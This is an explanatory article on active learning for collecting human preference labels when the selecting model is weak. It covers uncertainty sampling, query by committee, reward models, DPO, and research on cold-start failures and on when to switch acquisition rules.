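# Active learning for human feedback when the selecting model is weak

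## How a model chooses what people should label

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which a model helps decide which examples people will label. In ordinary supervised training, people label all the examples or a random subset, and the model trains on those labels. Active learning spreads the labelling over several rounds, and before each round a scoring rule selects the unlabelled examples whose labels look most useful. The aim is to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

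Needing fewer labels matters when each one takes a lot of work. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that labeling recorded speech phoneme by phoneme can take up to 400 times the length of the recording. Feedback on chatbots is also slow to collect, because a person comparing two long answers has to read both and perhaps check a few facts.

The *selector* is the model or rule that chooses which examples people label, and the *learner* is the model that trains on those labels. Often a single model is both. A selector is *weak* if it has seen few labels, if it is much smaller than the learner, or if its confidence poorly predicts where it is wrong.

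### One round of the loop

Suppose a company wants a model that predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. It has a pool of 50,000 prompts, each with two replies, and a label budget of 2,000 comparisons. It could proceed like this:

1. People compare 100 random pairs. These comparisons are the first labelled set, and the company trains the learner on them.
2. The trained model predicts a preference for each of the 49,900 pairs left in the pool, and an *acquisition rule*, a formula that scores candidates, turns each prediction into a number.
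3. The 100 pairs with the best scores become the next batch.
4. People say which reply in each of those pairs is better.
5. The company adds the new comparisons to the labelled set, retrains the model on everything so far, and goes back to the scoring step. After 19 such rounds the budget is gone.

To find out whether the scoring was worth doing, the company would have to train the same model on 2,000 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs as a *random baseline*.

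Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, describe essentially this loop. They thought a batch of one would be ideal, since every label could then inform the next choice, but allowed larger batches where scoring takes a lot of computation. Nobody retrains a large language model after each label, so batches are standard. A batch can be repetitive, though, because the 100 best-scoring pairs may all be versions of much the same question.

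*Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) writes the scoring step as a function of the labelled set, the pool and the current model. Acquisition rules differ in which of these inputs they rely on. Random choice uses none of them. A rule that relies heavily on the current model inherits that model's faults.

The examples in the pool can be collected or generated. In some early work the learner generated its own. Settles recounts that when Lang and Baum tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the images people had to label showed no recognisable symbol. Chatbot feedback combines the two approaches. The prompts usually come from real users, but a model writes the replies, so the pool changes whenever the model does.

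### Rules for scoring a candidate

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the examples about which the model is least sure. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $y$ on example $x$, and let $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ be its most probable and second most probable labels. Three formulas are in common use:

- Least confidence picks the highest value of $1 - P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x)$, which is the model's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong.
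- Margin picks the lowest value of $P(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) - P(\hat{y}_2 \mid x)$, the gap between the two front-runners.
- Entropy picks the highest value of $-\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x)$, which grows as the probability spreads more evenly over all the labels.

Say that people comparing two replies may answer "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". Here are four candidate pairs with invented predictions (entropy in natural logarithms, best score in each column in bold):

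| Candidate pair | A better | B better | Tie | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems about autumn | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.74 |
| Two explanations of a mortgage | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | **0.56** | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Two summaries of a news story | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.21 | **1.05** |
| A right and a wrong answer to a sum | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

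Each formula selects a different pair for labelling. The margin rule selects the pair of poems, for which the model has nearly ruled out a tie but cannot separate the other two answers. Entropy gives that pair a lower score because one answer is nearly ruled out. Settles suggests using entropy when the goal is good probabilities, and margin or least confidence when the goal is fewer wrong answers. He describes the experimental comparisons among the three as mixed. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) still lists least confidence and entropy among the standard choices.

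Without the tie option, though, there are only two labels, and all three formulas pick the example whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. Much preference data is collected this way, so for chatbot feedback the choice of formula matters less than the attention it gets in textbooks suggests. It matters more whether a predicted probability of 0.5 is meaningful.

On simple problems, a weak model can evidently choose useful examples for people to label. Settles trained a classifier to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a set of 2,000. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random choice, averaged over ten splits of the data. He also gives an illustrative example with two clouds of points, in which 30 random labels yield 70% accuracy and 30 chosen ones yield 90%. This example is weaker evidence, because the clouds overlap so little that a straight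 line down the middle would classify about 98% of points correctly, so the 70% looks like an unlucky draw.

Lewis and Gale reported a striking early result, a reduction in labels of up to 500-fold. The task was to find headlines in ten narrow categories among about 319,000 news titles. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 chosen headlines worked as well as 100,000 or more random ones. But the categories were very rare. The most common covered about one title in 200, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain roughly five examples, and for the rarest category it might contain none. Much of the saving therefore came from finding any positive examples. For six of the ten categories, the small chosen sample even beat the full training set. Lewis and Gale concluded that their classifier made poor use of large samples, which makes the savings from choosing headlines look larger. In ordinary preference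 data, nearly every comparison carries some information, so there is no reason to expect savings on that scale.

*Query by committee* uses several models instead of one and picks the examples on which they disagree. The models are trained on the same labelled set but differ in some way, such as their random starting point or the part of the data they saw. *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Truong, gives a small case with three models, two classes and three examples. On the first example, the models give the first class probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, so they vote two to one for it. They vote unanimously on the other two, so the first example goes to the labeller.

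A committee can distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability cannot. If two members both predict 0.5 for a pair of replies, their average is 0.5, but it is also 0.5 if one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1. Agreement on 0.5 suggests *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels, so more labels do not remove it. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 suggest *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more labels can reduce. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) measures how much the members disagree by subtracting the average entropy of their individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. The score is 0 when both members predict 0.5, and 0.37 when they predict 0.9 and 0.1.

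*Expected model change* looks for the labels that would move the model furthest. In the version that Settles describes, expected gradient length, the rule works out for each possible label how large a training step that label would cause, then averages the sizes using the model's own probabilities for the labels:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \lVert \nabla \ell(x, y) \rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(x, y)$ is the vector of parameter adjustments that training on $x$ with label $y$ would call for. Settles warns that an example can score high just because one of its features has an unusually large value.

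All of these rules can waste labels on odd examples. A model may be completely undecided between two nonsensical replies to a garbled prompt, but labelling them would not help with normal prompts. Settles describes a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by the candidate's average similarity to the rest of the pool. This accounts for *typicality*, or how densely similar examples surround the candidate. *Diversity* rules go further and choose a batch that is spread across the pool. They aim for *coverage*, which means that as much of the pool as possible lies close to some labelled example. Typicality and coverage can be computed without knowing any labels, but they require a sensible measure of similarity, which today normally comes from the internal features of a pretrained model.

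### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

A *preference comparison* is a label saying which of two responses to the same prompt is better. To learn from such labels, developers generally assume that every response has a hidden score, or reward, and that people choose the higher-scoring one more often as the gap widens. The usual formula bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. For a prompt $x$ with responses $a$ and $b$,

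$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of one gives 0.73, and a gap of three gives 0.95. A *reward model* is a neural network that computes $r$. Developers train it by lowering $-\log \sigma(r(x, a_w) - r(x, a_l))$ over the labelled set, with $a_w$ the response that people chose and $a_l$ the one they rejected.

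The formula uses only the gap between two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would change no prediction, so a single reward has no meaning alone. A gap near zero is ambiguous, as in the committee example. The reward model may have learned from many comparisons that the two responses are equally good, or it may have learned nothing relevant to either.

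The acquisition rules apply directly to reward models. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs with the smallest reward gap. For the simplest reward model, a weighted sum of features, the expected gradient length is $2p(1-p)\lVert d \rVert$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that response $a$ wins and $d$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The factor $2p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, and $\lVert d \rVert$ is large when the responses differ a lot, so two nearly identical replies get a low score even when $p$ is near 0.5. Chatbot pairs should be scored this way because many differ by only a few words, and uncertainty sampling alone doesn't account for how similar the replies are.

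The *policy* is the model whose behaviour the developers want to shape, here the chatbot. In the standard arrangement they train it by reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying from the version they began with:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

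*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. For the best policy under that objective, the reward of a response equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the gap, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)$$

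Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, which in effect makes the chatbot its own reward model. If the chatbot also supplies the scores for choosing comparisons, the selector, learner and policy are all the same network.

Training a policy requires people to keep supplying feedback, whereas a set of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difference in his essay *Efficient feedback*. Ratings of a chatbot's answers apply only to the answers it has already given, and it gives different ones as it improves. *On-policy* responses, those that the current version of the policy generates, are therefore always short of labels, even for a developer with plenty of older data.

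Christiano favoured approaches to AI control that use a lot of human interaction, and he thought the cost of that interaction was already holding up research on them. He listed three ways to get more from scarce human input. The first was to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and use its predictions in their place, as reward models now do. The second was active learning, in which people look at the most informative cases instead of all cases or a random subset. The third was semi-supervised learning, which combines human feedback with other labelled and unlabelled data. He also argued for collecting comparisons rather than absolute scores, because a comparison keeps its meaning as the system improves, whereas a scale from one to ten would need constant readjustment.

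### Choosing before knowing

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) introduces the subject with a mathematical best case. A boundary lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every point to its left in one class and every point to its right in the other. A learner that always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval locates the boundary to within a thousandth after ten labels. With random points, it would need on the order of a thousand labels or more. The method works because every label is correct and, at each step, the labels so far determine exactly which interval contains the boundary.

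A neural network offers no such guarantee. The selector needs labels to choose well, but it only gets labels for the pairs it chooses. DPO is the clearest example. Before any training, the policy and its starting version are identical, so both logarithms in the formula are zero and every pair in the pool has a predicted probability of exactly 0.5. Uncertainty sampling then has no basis for choosing among the 50,000 candidates.

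A little training can make matters worse. Suppose the longer reply happened to win nearly all of the first 20 comparisons, and the reward model learned to add 0.02 points per word. If a wrong answer is 150 words longer than a right one, it scores three points higher, and the model gives it a 95% chance of winning. A person would choose the right answer, and the company should want that label because it would correct the model. But uncertainty sampling ranks this pair near the bottom of the list, because the model's prediction is far from 50%. It fills the batch with pairs of equal length instead. Those comparisons still help, because the model has to find some other difference between the replies, but the direct correction may come late or never.

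Cohn and colleagues found the same failure in a network that had to learn the outline of two separate regions. The initial random sample contained no point from inside the right-hand region. They then requested labels for points where the network's output fell between 0.1 and 0.9, and after ten rounds every request had still been on the left-hand side. They argued that selection should depend on how much all the networks that fit the labels equally well differ from one another, whereas the output of one trained network reflects only the uncertainty within that network. Training also tends to produce sharp boundaries where there are no data. Their remedy was to train two networks, one assigning as much of the space to the target as the labels allowed and one as little, and to request labels where the two differed. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, an earlier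 paper on the approach, dates from 1989, so researchers have known about the problem for almost as long as they have applied active learning to neural networks.

"Weak" covers three conditions here, and they call for different treatment.

The most obvious reason a selecting model is weak is a shortage of labels. Lewis and Gale remarked that perhaps the hardest requirement of their method was that a classifier rank examples by its own certainty after very little training data, and they had to adjust the training procedure to make it work properly on small samples. This problem goes away as each round adds labels. Until then, it is sensible to choose examples by a criterion that doesn't depend on labels, such as typicality or coverage, and to have the model choose later.

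The selecting model is usually small by choice. Scoring a whole pool of examples with a very large model is expensive, so developers may use a cheaper one. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that as early as 1994 Lewis and Catlett chose examples with a different model from the one that made the final predictions, and still reached a low error rate with far fewer labels than random sampling needed. More labels will not necessarily help a small selector, because it may have nothing left to gain from examples that are still hard for a larger learner. If the examples that suit the selector do not also suit the learner, the remedy is a different selector.

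A selecting model of any size, trained on any number of labels, can be poor at judging where it is wrong. This weakness is also the least likely to correct itself, because an overconfident model avoids selecting comparisons in the areas where it is wrong. A better estimate of uncertainty helps, for instance from a committee of models, as does choosing part of every batch at random, since random picks reach those areas regardless of what the model predicts. However, a committee is useful only to the extent that its members differ. If length explained all 20 of the first comparisons, five reward models trained on them may well all learn to judge by length and therefore agree.

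## Why a model with few labels chooses badly

Cold start is usually, and often correctly, explained by the inability of a model with few labels to estimate its own uncertainty. But uncertainty sampling can also do worse than random selection when its estimates are accurate, because a model that hasn't yet learned the easy examples learns little from hard ones.

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, separated the two problems in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on the entire dataset and used its margins to choose images for a second network, so the information about which images were hard was reliable. The second network started with ten labels and got ten more in each round. On average over 100 trained models, choosing the hardest images gave poor accuracy, lower than ordinary uncertainty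 sampling. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that ordinary sampling does better because its uncertainty estimates are so unreliable at this stage that its choices are close to random.

### Easy examples first, hard ones later

Hacohen and colleagues account for this with a simplified pool made of two regions. The easy region holds a share $p$ of the examples and the hard region holds the rest. A separate learner trains on each region, so a label in one has no effect on the other. Let $E(m)$ be the expected error in the easy region after $m$ labels there. In the hard region the error after $m$ labels is $E(\alpha m)$, which means that one hard label does the work of $\alpha$ easy ones. With $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard region, the error over the whole pool is

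$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

Random choice splits $m$ labels in proportion to the size of the regions, so $m_1 = pm$ and $m_2 = (1-p)m$. Now move a small number of labels, $\Delta$, from the hard region to the easy one. The error becomes

$$p\,E(pm + \Delta) + (1-p)\,E\big(\alpha((1-p)m - \Delta)\big)$$

and its rate of change as $\Delta$ grows from zero is

$$p\,E'(pm) - \alpha(1-p)\,E'\big(\alpha(1-p)m\big)$$

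The move helps if this rate is negative. More labels always reduce the error in this model, so $E'$ is negative everywhere, and dividing through by $p\,E'(\alpha(1-p)m)$ reverses the inequality. Labels should therefore move towards the easy region when

$$\frac{E'(pm)}{E'(\alpha(1-p)m)} > \frac{\alpha(1-p)}{p}$$

and towards the hard region when the left side is the smaller one. The left side compares how steeply the error is still falling in the two regions. The right side is fixed for a given pool, and it is below 1 because Hacohen and colleagues count a region as easier only if $\alpha < p/(1-p)$. With no labels at all, the two slopes are equal and the left side is 1. The first labels should therefore always favour the easy region. Uncertainty sampling favours the hard region from the start, so in this model it is a good rule that developers apply too early.

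Their example uses $E(m) = e^{-m}$, with 80% of the pool in the easy region and $\alpha = 0.1$. The ratio of slopes is $e^{-0.8m}/e^{-0.02m} = e^{-0.78m}$, and the threshold is $0.1 \times 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.025$. The two are equal at $m = \ln(40)/0.78$, or about 4.7. The values on either side of that point are far apart:

| $m$ | Fall in error per extra easy label | Fall in error per extra hard label | Error with random choice |
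|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.020 | 56% |
| 4.7 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 16% |

An easy label is worth about 18 hard ones at $m = 1$, but by $m = 10$ a hard label is worth about 60 easy ones. When the best strategy changes from easy labels to hard ones, the error is about 2% in the easy region and still 91% in the hard region. The time to switch is therefore when the model has almost finished learning the easy part of the pool, which can happen while it is still bad at the rest.

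A developer cannot plan a labeling budget from the 4.7 alone. With $E(m) = e^{-m}$, one unit of $m$ is the number of labels needed to cut the error in the easy region by 63%. If that takes 100 labels, the flip comes at about 470, and if it takes 1,000, at about 4,700. The curve also starts at an error of 100%, although random guessing between two classes would be wrong only half the time. To convert $m$ into labels, a developer would need to know the learning curve, which depends on labels that nobody has collected yet. Hacohen and colleagues leave locating the flip in real tasks to future work.

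Hacohen and colleagues prove that the preference flips if the error falls faster than any power of the number of labels and some technical conditions hold. They show that a linear classifier's error stays below an exponential curve if a gap separates the classes, and they report similar behaviour for neural networks. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The preference also flips, though later, for two curves that fall more slowly than the exponential. With the same $p$ and $\alpha$, the flip moves to about 7.9 for $E(m) = 1/(1+m)$ and to about 19 for $1/\sqrt{1+m}$.

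The result depends more on the assumption that the regions are independent. In a real reward model, comparing two difficult legal answers may also improve predictions about simple ones, which would weaken the case for starting with easy examples. The test also shows only which way to move a few labels from the random split, not how many to move, and real pools don't come with the easy examples marked.

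Hacohen and colleagues show that the most common examples form an easy region for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known example. Their algorithm, TypiClust, therefore chooses typical examples. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and two 100-class image collections, with one to ten labels per class in each round, the standard rules based on uncertainty or coverage did no better than random choice and sometimes worse.

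### Many features and few labels

Uncertainty sampling can also fail when no region is harder than another and every label is correct. In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) studied logistic regression with far more features than labels. They assumed that a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, and in one version the selector picked the examples closest to that true boundary. They proved that random choice still gives a lower error when the label budget is small. Using the true boundary led to a higher error than using the model's own rough estimate of it.

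In their setting, one feature carries the signal, and its sign is the correct label. The other $d-1$ features are random noise. With $n$ labels and $n$ much smaller than $d$, many boundaries separate the labelled examples perfectly, and standard training settles on the one that leaves the widest gap. This boundary is close to what one would get by multiplying each labelled example by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and taking the average. The average has two parts:

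- On the signal feature, every labelled example contributes its distance from the true boundary. The result is the average distance, $M$.
- On each noise feature, positive and negative values mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Over all the noise features, the remainders combine to a length of about $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$.

The tilt of the learned boundary away from the true one is the ratio of noise to signal:

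$$T \approx \frac{\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}{M}$$

Uncertainty sampling picks examples near the boundary, so it makes $M$ small and the tilt large. An earlier workshop paper, *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022), also interprets the proof as showing that the average distance of the labelled examples from the true boundary determines the error.

Suppose there are 1,000 noise features and 100 labels, so the top of the fraction is about 3.2. If randomly chosen examples lie at an average distance of 2 from the true boundary, the tilt is 1.6. The classifier's score for a new example at distance 2 is then 2 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, and it misclassifies the example about 10% of the time. If the selector picks examples at an average distance of 0.5, the tilt is 6.3 and the error on the same new example is about 38%. This approximation holds only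 while labels are scarce relative to features. With plenty of labels, examples near the boundary help to locate it, and uncertainty sampling does better than random selection.

The damage depends on how well separated the classes are. If few examples lie near the boundary, even the closest ones are a reasonable distance away, and $M$ stays large. Țifrea and colleagues checked this on 15 real datasets from fields including finance, chemistry and the study of tissue samples. Each dataset had more than 100 features, and they removed the examples that a linear classifier trained on all the data got wrong, which favoured uncertainty sampling. They ran the comparison from 100 different starting sets of six random labels. On most of the datasets, random choice was more likely to win over a wide range of small budgets, before uncertainty sampling overtook it. On nine of the 15, uncertainty sampling's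 median largest gain in that range was smaller than its median largest loss. When they deleted the 25% or 50% of examples closest to the true boundary, uncertainty sampling improved a lot and beat random choice at many budgets, even on the dataset where it had done worst.

A developer cannot copy that last step, because the true boundary is unknown. Țifrea and colleagues tried excluding the examples closest to the model's own boundary, but this didn't help because that boundary was too inaccurate to identify the right ones. Choosing some examples at random still did worse than choosing all of them at random at many budgets. A coverage rule did better than uncertainty sampling but often did worse than random choice. Including random picks in every batch is a sensible protection against blind spots, but it doesn't make up for the labels wasted on the rest of the batch.

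The result is relevant to reward models because the simplest kind, a weighted sum of features trained on comparisons, is logistic regression on the difference between two responses' feature vectors. Language models typically supply thousands of features, so a company with 100 comparisons is well inside the range where labels are scarce. Pretrained features overlap heavily, so the number of directions that matter may be much smaller than the number of features, which would make the problem milder. But human labels are least consistent when two responses are nearly equal in quality, which makes the problem worse, and the theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes perfect labels. Țifrea and colleagues also found that uncertainty sampling performed poorly with neural networks on images, but they leave open whether the same geometry is responsible.

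### How the final error limits the gain

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, considered logistic regression with plenty of labels. They measured the benefit as data efficiency, which is the number of random labels that reach a given error divided by the number of chosen labels that reach the same error. A value of 5 means that uncertainty sampling needs a fifth of the labels. They found that this value depends mainly on the error that the model would still make after unlimited training data, written $\text{Err}$:

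$$\frac{1}{4\,\text{Err}} < \text{data efficiency} < \frac{1}{2\,\text{Err}}$$

In logistic regression, a label on an example with predicted probability $q$ carries information in proportion to $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $q = 0.99$. Once the model's decision boundary is accurate, uncertainty sampling gets close to 0.25 from every label, whereas random sampling gets the average of $q(1-q)$ over the pool.

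If the model's probabilities are accurate, its chance of being wrong on an example is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. Multiplying that chance by the larger of the two, which lies between 0.5 and 1, gives $q(1-q)$. The pool average of $q(1-q)$ is therefore between $\text{Err}/2$ and $\text{Err}$, and dividing 0.25 by these values gives the two bounds.

For a final error of 5%, the formula gives a saving of between five and ten times. For 30%, it gives between 0.8 and 1.7 times, so there may be almost nothing to gain. This matters for chatbot feedback because people often disagree about which response is better. If even the best possible reward model would mispredict 30% of people's choices, uncertainty sampling cannot save many labels in this analysis, however good the selector becomes.

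The experiments agree with the formula fairly well. Mussmann and Liang selected 21 real classification tasks from 7,968 datasets on OpenML, a public repository, keeping only tasks with fewer than 100 features and at least 10,000 examples. They allowed 1,000 labels per task, the first 100 chosen at random. Data efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the final error, and uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling wherever the final error was below 10%. In an artificial case with two clouds of points close together, it saved less than a tenth of the labels. When the clouds were further apart, about 200 chosen labels worked as well as 1,000 random ones.

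For neural networks, Mussmann and Liang cite another team's results on three image tasks. Uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed by a factor of six when the error was 1% and a factor of two at 10%, but it saved no labels at 35%. The savings shrink as error rises, as expected, but the formula predicts a factor of at least 25 for the first task, so it can overstate the benefit when the model is most accurate.

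The formula also describes the limit as the number of labels grows, so it doesn't guarantee that uncertainty sampling helps at the start. In Țifrea and colleagues' theorem, uncertainty sampling does worse than random choice even though the final error is zero, for which the formula predicts an unlimited saving in labels. The two results are compatible because Mussmann and Liang had at least ten labels per feature by the end, while Țifrea and colleagues had at most one label for every four features. Separation between the classes helps uncertainty sampling in both cases. With many labels, it makes random choice waste effort on examples the model already predicts correctly, and with few labels, it keeps the chosen examples from lying too close to the boundary.

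Based on their findings, Mussmann and Liang recommend choosing examples at random until the test error falls below 10%, then switching to uncertainty sampling. This rule is reasonable for tasks with clear answers. For ordinary preference data, the error may never fall that far, in which case the developer would never switch.

### Groups missing from the first batch

Accurate uncertainty estimates would fix a different failure, *sampling bias*, in which the examples the selector chooses misrepresent the pool. Sampling bias kept Cohn and colleagues' network from querying one of its two target regions, and it can happen with a single feature.

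Suppose a company wants a model to flag rude chatbot replies. It has 10,000 replies, each with a score from 0 to 10 for harsh wording, and they fall into three groups (all figures invented):

| Group | Number of replies | Typical score | Correct label | Model's probability of "rude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite answers | 6,000 | 1 | Fine | 0.08 |
| Insults to the user | 3,700 | 6 | Rude | 0.92 |
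| Lines for a stage villain, at the user's request | 300 | 9 | Fine | 0.996 |

The company labels 20 random replies. The chance that none of them is a villain's line is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%. In that case the labeled replies are polite answers with low scores and insults with higher ones, and the model puts its threshold in the middle, at 3.5. The last column shows the probabilities if the log-odds of "rude" rise by one for each point of the score. The model is most confident about the villains' lines, for which it has no labels, and it is wrong about nearly all of them.

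Uncertainty sampling now selects replies with scores near 3.5. Their labels confirm the threshold, so the model becomes more confident on both sides of it and the villain's lines stay at the bottom of the list. They would be labelled only after nearly all of the other 9,700 replies. Until then, the model's error cannot fall below about 3%, and none of the collected labels reveals the mistake. A random sample of 400 replies would contain about 12 of the villain's lines, enough for a flexible model to learn the exception. Even one such label could start the correction by pulling the predictions for similar replies towards 0.5, which would make the selector more likely to choose them.

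The size of the first random batch determines how likely this is. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the pool, it takes about $3/s$ random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. That is about 100 labels for a group of 3%, but 3,000 for a group of 0.1%, which is more than the whole budget of 2,000 comparisons in the earlier example. Random choice alone therefore reliably includes only fairly large groups.

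*Cold-Start Active Correlation Clustering* (Aronsson, Wu and Chehreghani, 2025) reports this bias in a related task, sorting objects into groups by asking whether two of them belong together. The baseline selector asked about the pairs with the highest entropy. When it started with no answers, it kept asking about a narrow part of the collection and needed many questions to find the overall grouping. It worked very well when given 1% of the correct answers in advance, but much worse when given 0.1%. For 5,000 objects, 1% is about 125,000 answers, which is too many for this to be a practical remedy.

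They proposed spreading the questions over all the current groups and the pairs of groups. On artificial data with ten groups, this did better than starting with random questions, and switching to the entropy rule after 20 rounds worked best. They found that switching point by trying several on the data, which a developer who is paying for answers cannot do. Never switching was worse, so the entropy rule was useful once the selector had answers from across the collection. Switching from easy to hard examples helps in a similar way in Hacohen and colleagues' model.

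### Three phases in image data

Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, tried to fit typicality, coverage and uncertainty into one sequence. They began with a known upper bound on a model's true error, which has four parts:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_S(h) + d_{\mathcal{F}}(P_X, P_Q) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\ell \circ \mathcal{H} \circ S) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

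- $\hat{R}_S(h)$ is the empirical risk, the average loss of the model $h$ on its labelled set $S$.
- $d_{\mathcal{F}}(P_X, P_Q)$ is the mismatch between the pool and the examples that the selector tends to pick. Random choice keeps it small.
- The Rademacher term measures complexity, meaning how well models of this type could fit purely random labels on the chosen examples.
- The last part shrinks as the number of labels $m$ grows. The constant $c$ depends on the loss, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

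Machnio and colleagues propose that at any moment one of these parts is the main obstacle, and that the best acquisition rule is the one that reduces it. They prove that the largest part must sometimes change during labelling. The mismatch and the last part tend to zero, while noisy labels keep the empirical risk above some minimum, so if the mismatch is the largest part at the start, it cannot remain the largest.

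This proof establishes much less than a sequence of three phases. It assumes that the selector eventually gives every part of the pool some chance of selection, so it doesn't cover the villain's lines. It also requires the proportions in the labelled set to match those in the pool. Labelling the whole pool would ensure this, but giving every part some chance of selection is not enough.

Machnio and colleagues derived the phases from measurements of simpler quantities, because the parts of the bound are too hard to compute for neural networks. For the mismatch, they compared the class frequencies in the labelled set with those in the full dataset and measured how far typical examples lie from the nearest labelled one. For coverage, they used the average distance between neighbouring labelled examples. For empirical risk, they used the drop in loss on each new batch after retraining, and for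 complexity, the size of the network's weights. They then fitted straight-line segments to these measurements and looked for points where the slopes changed.

On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, they describe the phases as follows:

| Phase | Number of labels | Main obstacle | Rules that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Up to about 5,000 | Labelled set does not resemble the pool | Typicality, about 2 percentage points ahead |
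| Transition | About 5,000 to 25,000 | Gaps in coverage, and complexity | Coverage |
| Model-driven | Beyond about 30,000 | Remaining errors on ambiguous examples | Uncertainty, and mixtures of uncertainty and diversity |

The boundaries are less definite than the table suggests. The fitted breakpoints were at 6,700 and 37,900 labels, so the second came much later than the description implies. By then, people would have labelled three quarters of the photographs, and a project using active learning to save money would normally have stopped long before. Taken literally, these results mean that uncertainty sampling is the best rule only after most of the possible saving has gone.

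There is also little reason to insist on exactly three phases. Machnio and colleagues compared fits with one to five segments using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra breakpoints. The score kept improving up to five segments on all four combinations of dataset and features, but they preferred three as the simplest description that captured the main changes. On CIFAR-100, a single segment explained 98.5% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for three.

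They say the phases always come in the same order, but they report that coverage became important again late in some runs, including on images of skin lesions when they added labels in small batches. A gradual shift in emphasis, with some backtracking, fits these results better than three separate stages.

Pretraining had the clearest effect. When Machnio and colleagues trained a simple classifier on fixed features from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, the breakpoints on CIFAR-100 fell from 6,700 and 37,900 labels to 700 and 11,000. The photographs and classes were the same, but the features already grouped similar images together, so fewer labels were enough to represent the pool. The quality of the features also mattered. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, the typicality rule barely beat random choice with one set of pretrained features but passed 50% accuracy with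 another, using the same number of labels.

To test whether the breakpoints were useful, Machnio and colleagues built a strategy that switches rules at each one, from typicality to coverage and then to uncertainty. It did better than using any one rule throughout, but they show this mainly through rankings, which don't show the size of the improvement. They also found that switching helped less when the rule for a phase was weak, and they recommend choosing among strong rules as labelling proceeds instead of following a fixed sequence.

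The larger limitation is that the breakpoints were located by analysing completed runs. A developer with 500 labels has no completed run, so the experiment supports switching but doesn't show how to decide when to switch.

### Do the phases carry over to language?

Machnio and colleagues tested only images, so the claim that feedback on chatbots goes through the same phases is an extrapolation. It has some support, because neither the four-part bound nor Hacohen and colleagues' threshold test depends on the type of data, and language models have pretrained features that should shorten the early phase as SimCLR did.

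With labelled photographs, one of the main signs of the first phase was that some classes had too few labels. Preference comparisons have no equivalent sign, because it is arbitrary which response a developer lists first. If the order is random, "A is better" and "B is better" will each make up about half of the labels, whichever pairs the selector picks. The mismatch would have to show up in the prompts and responses instead.

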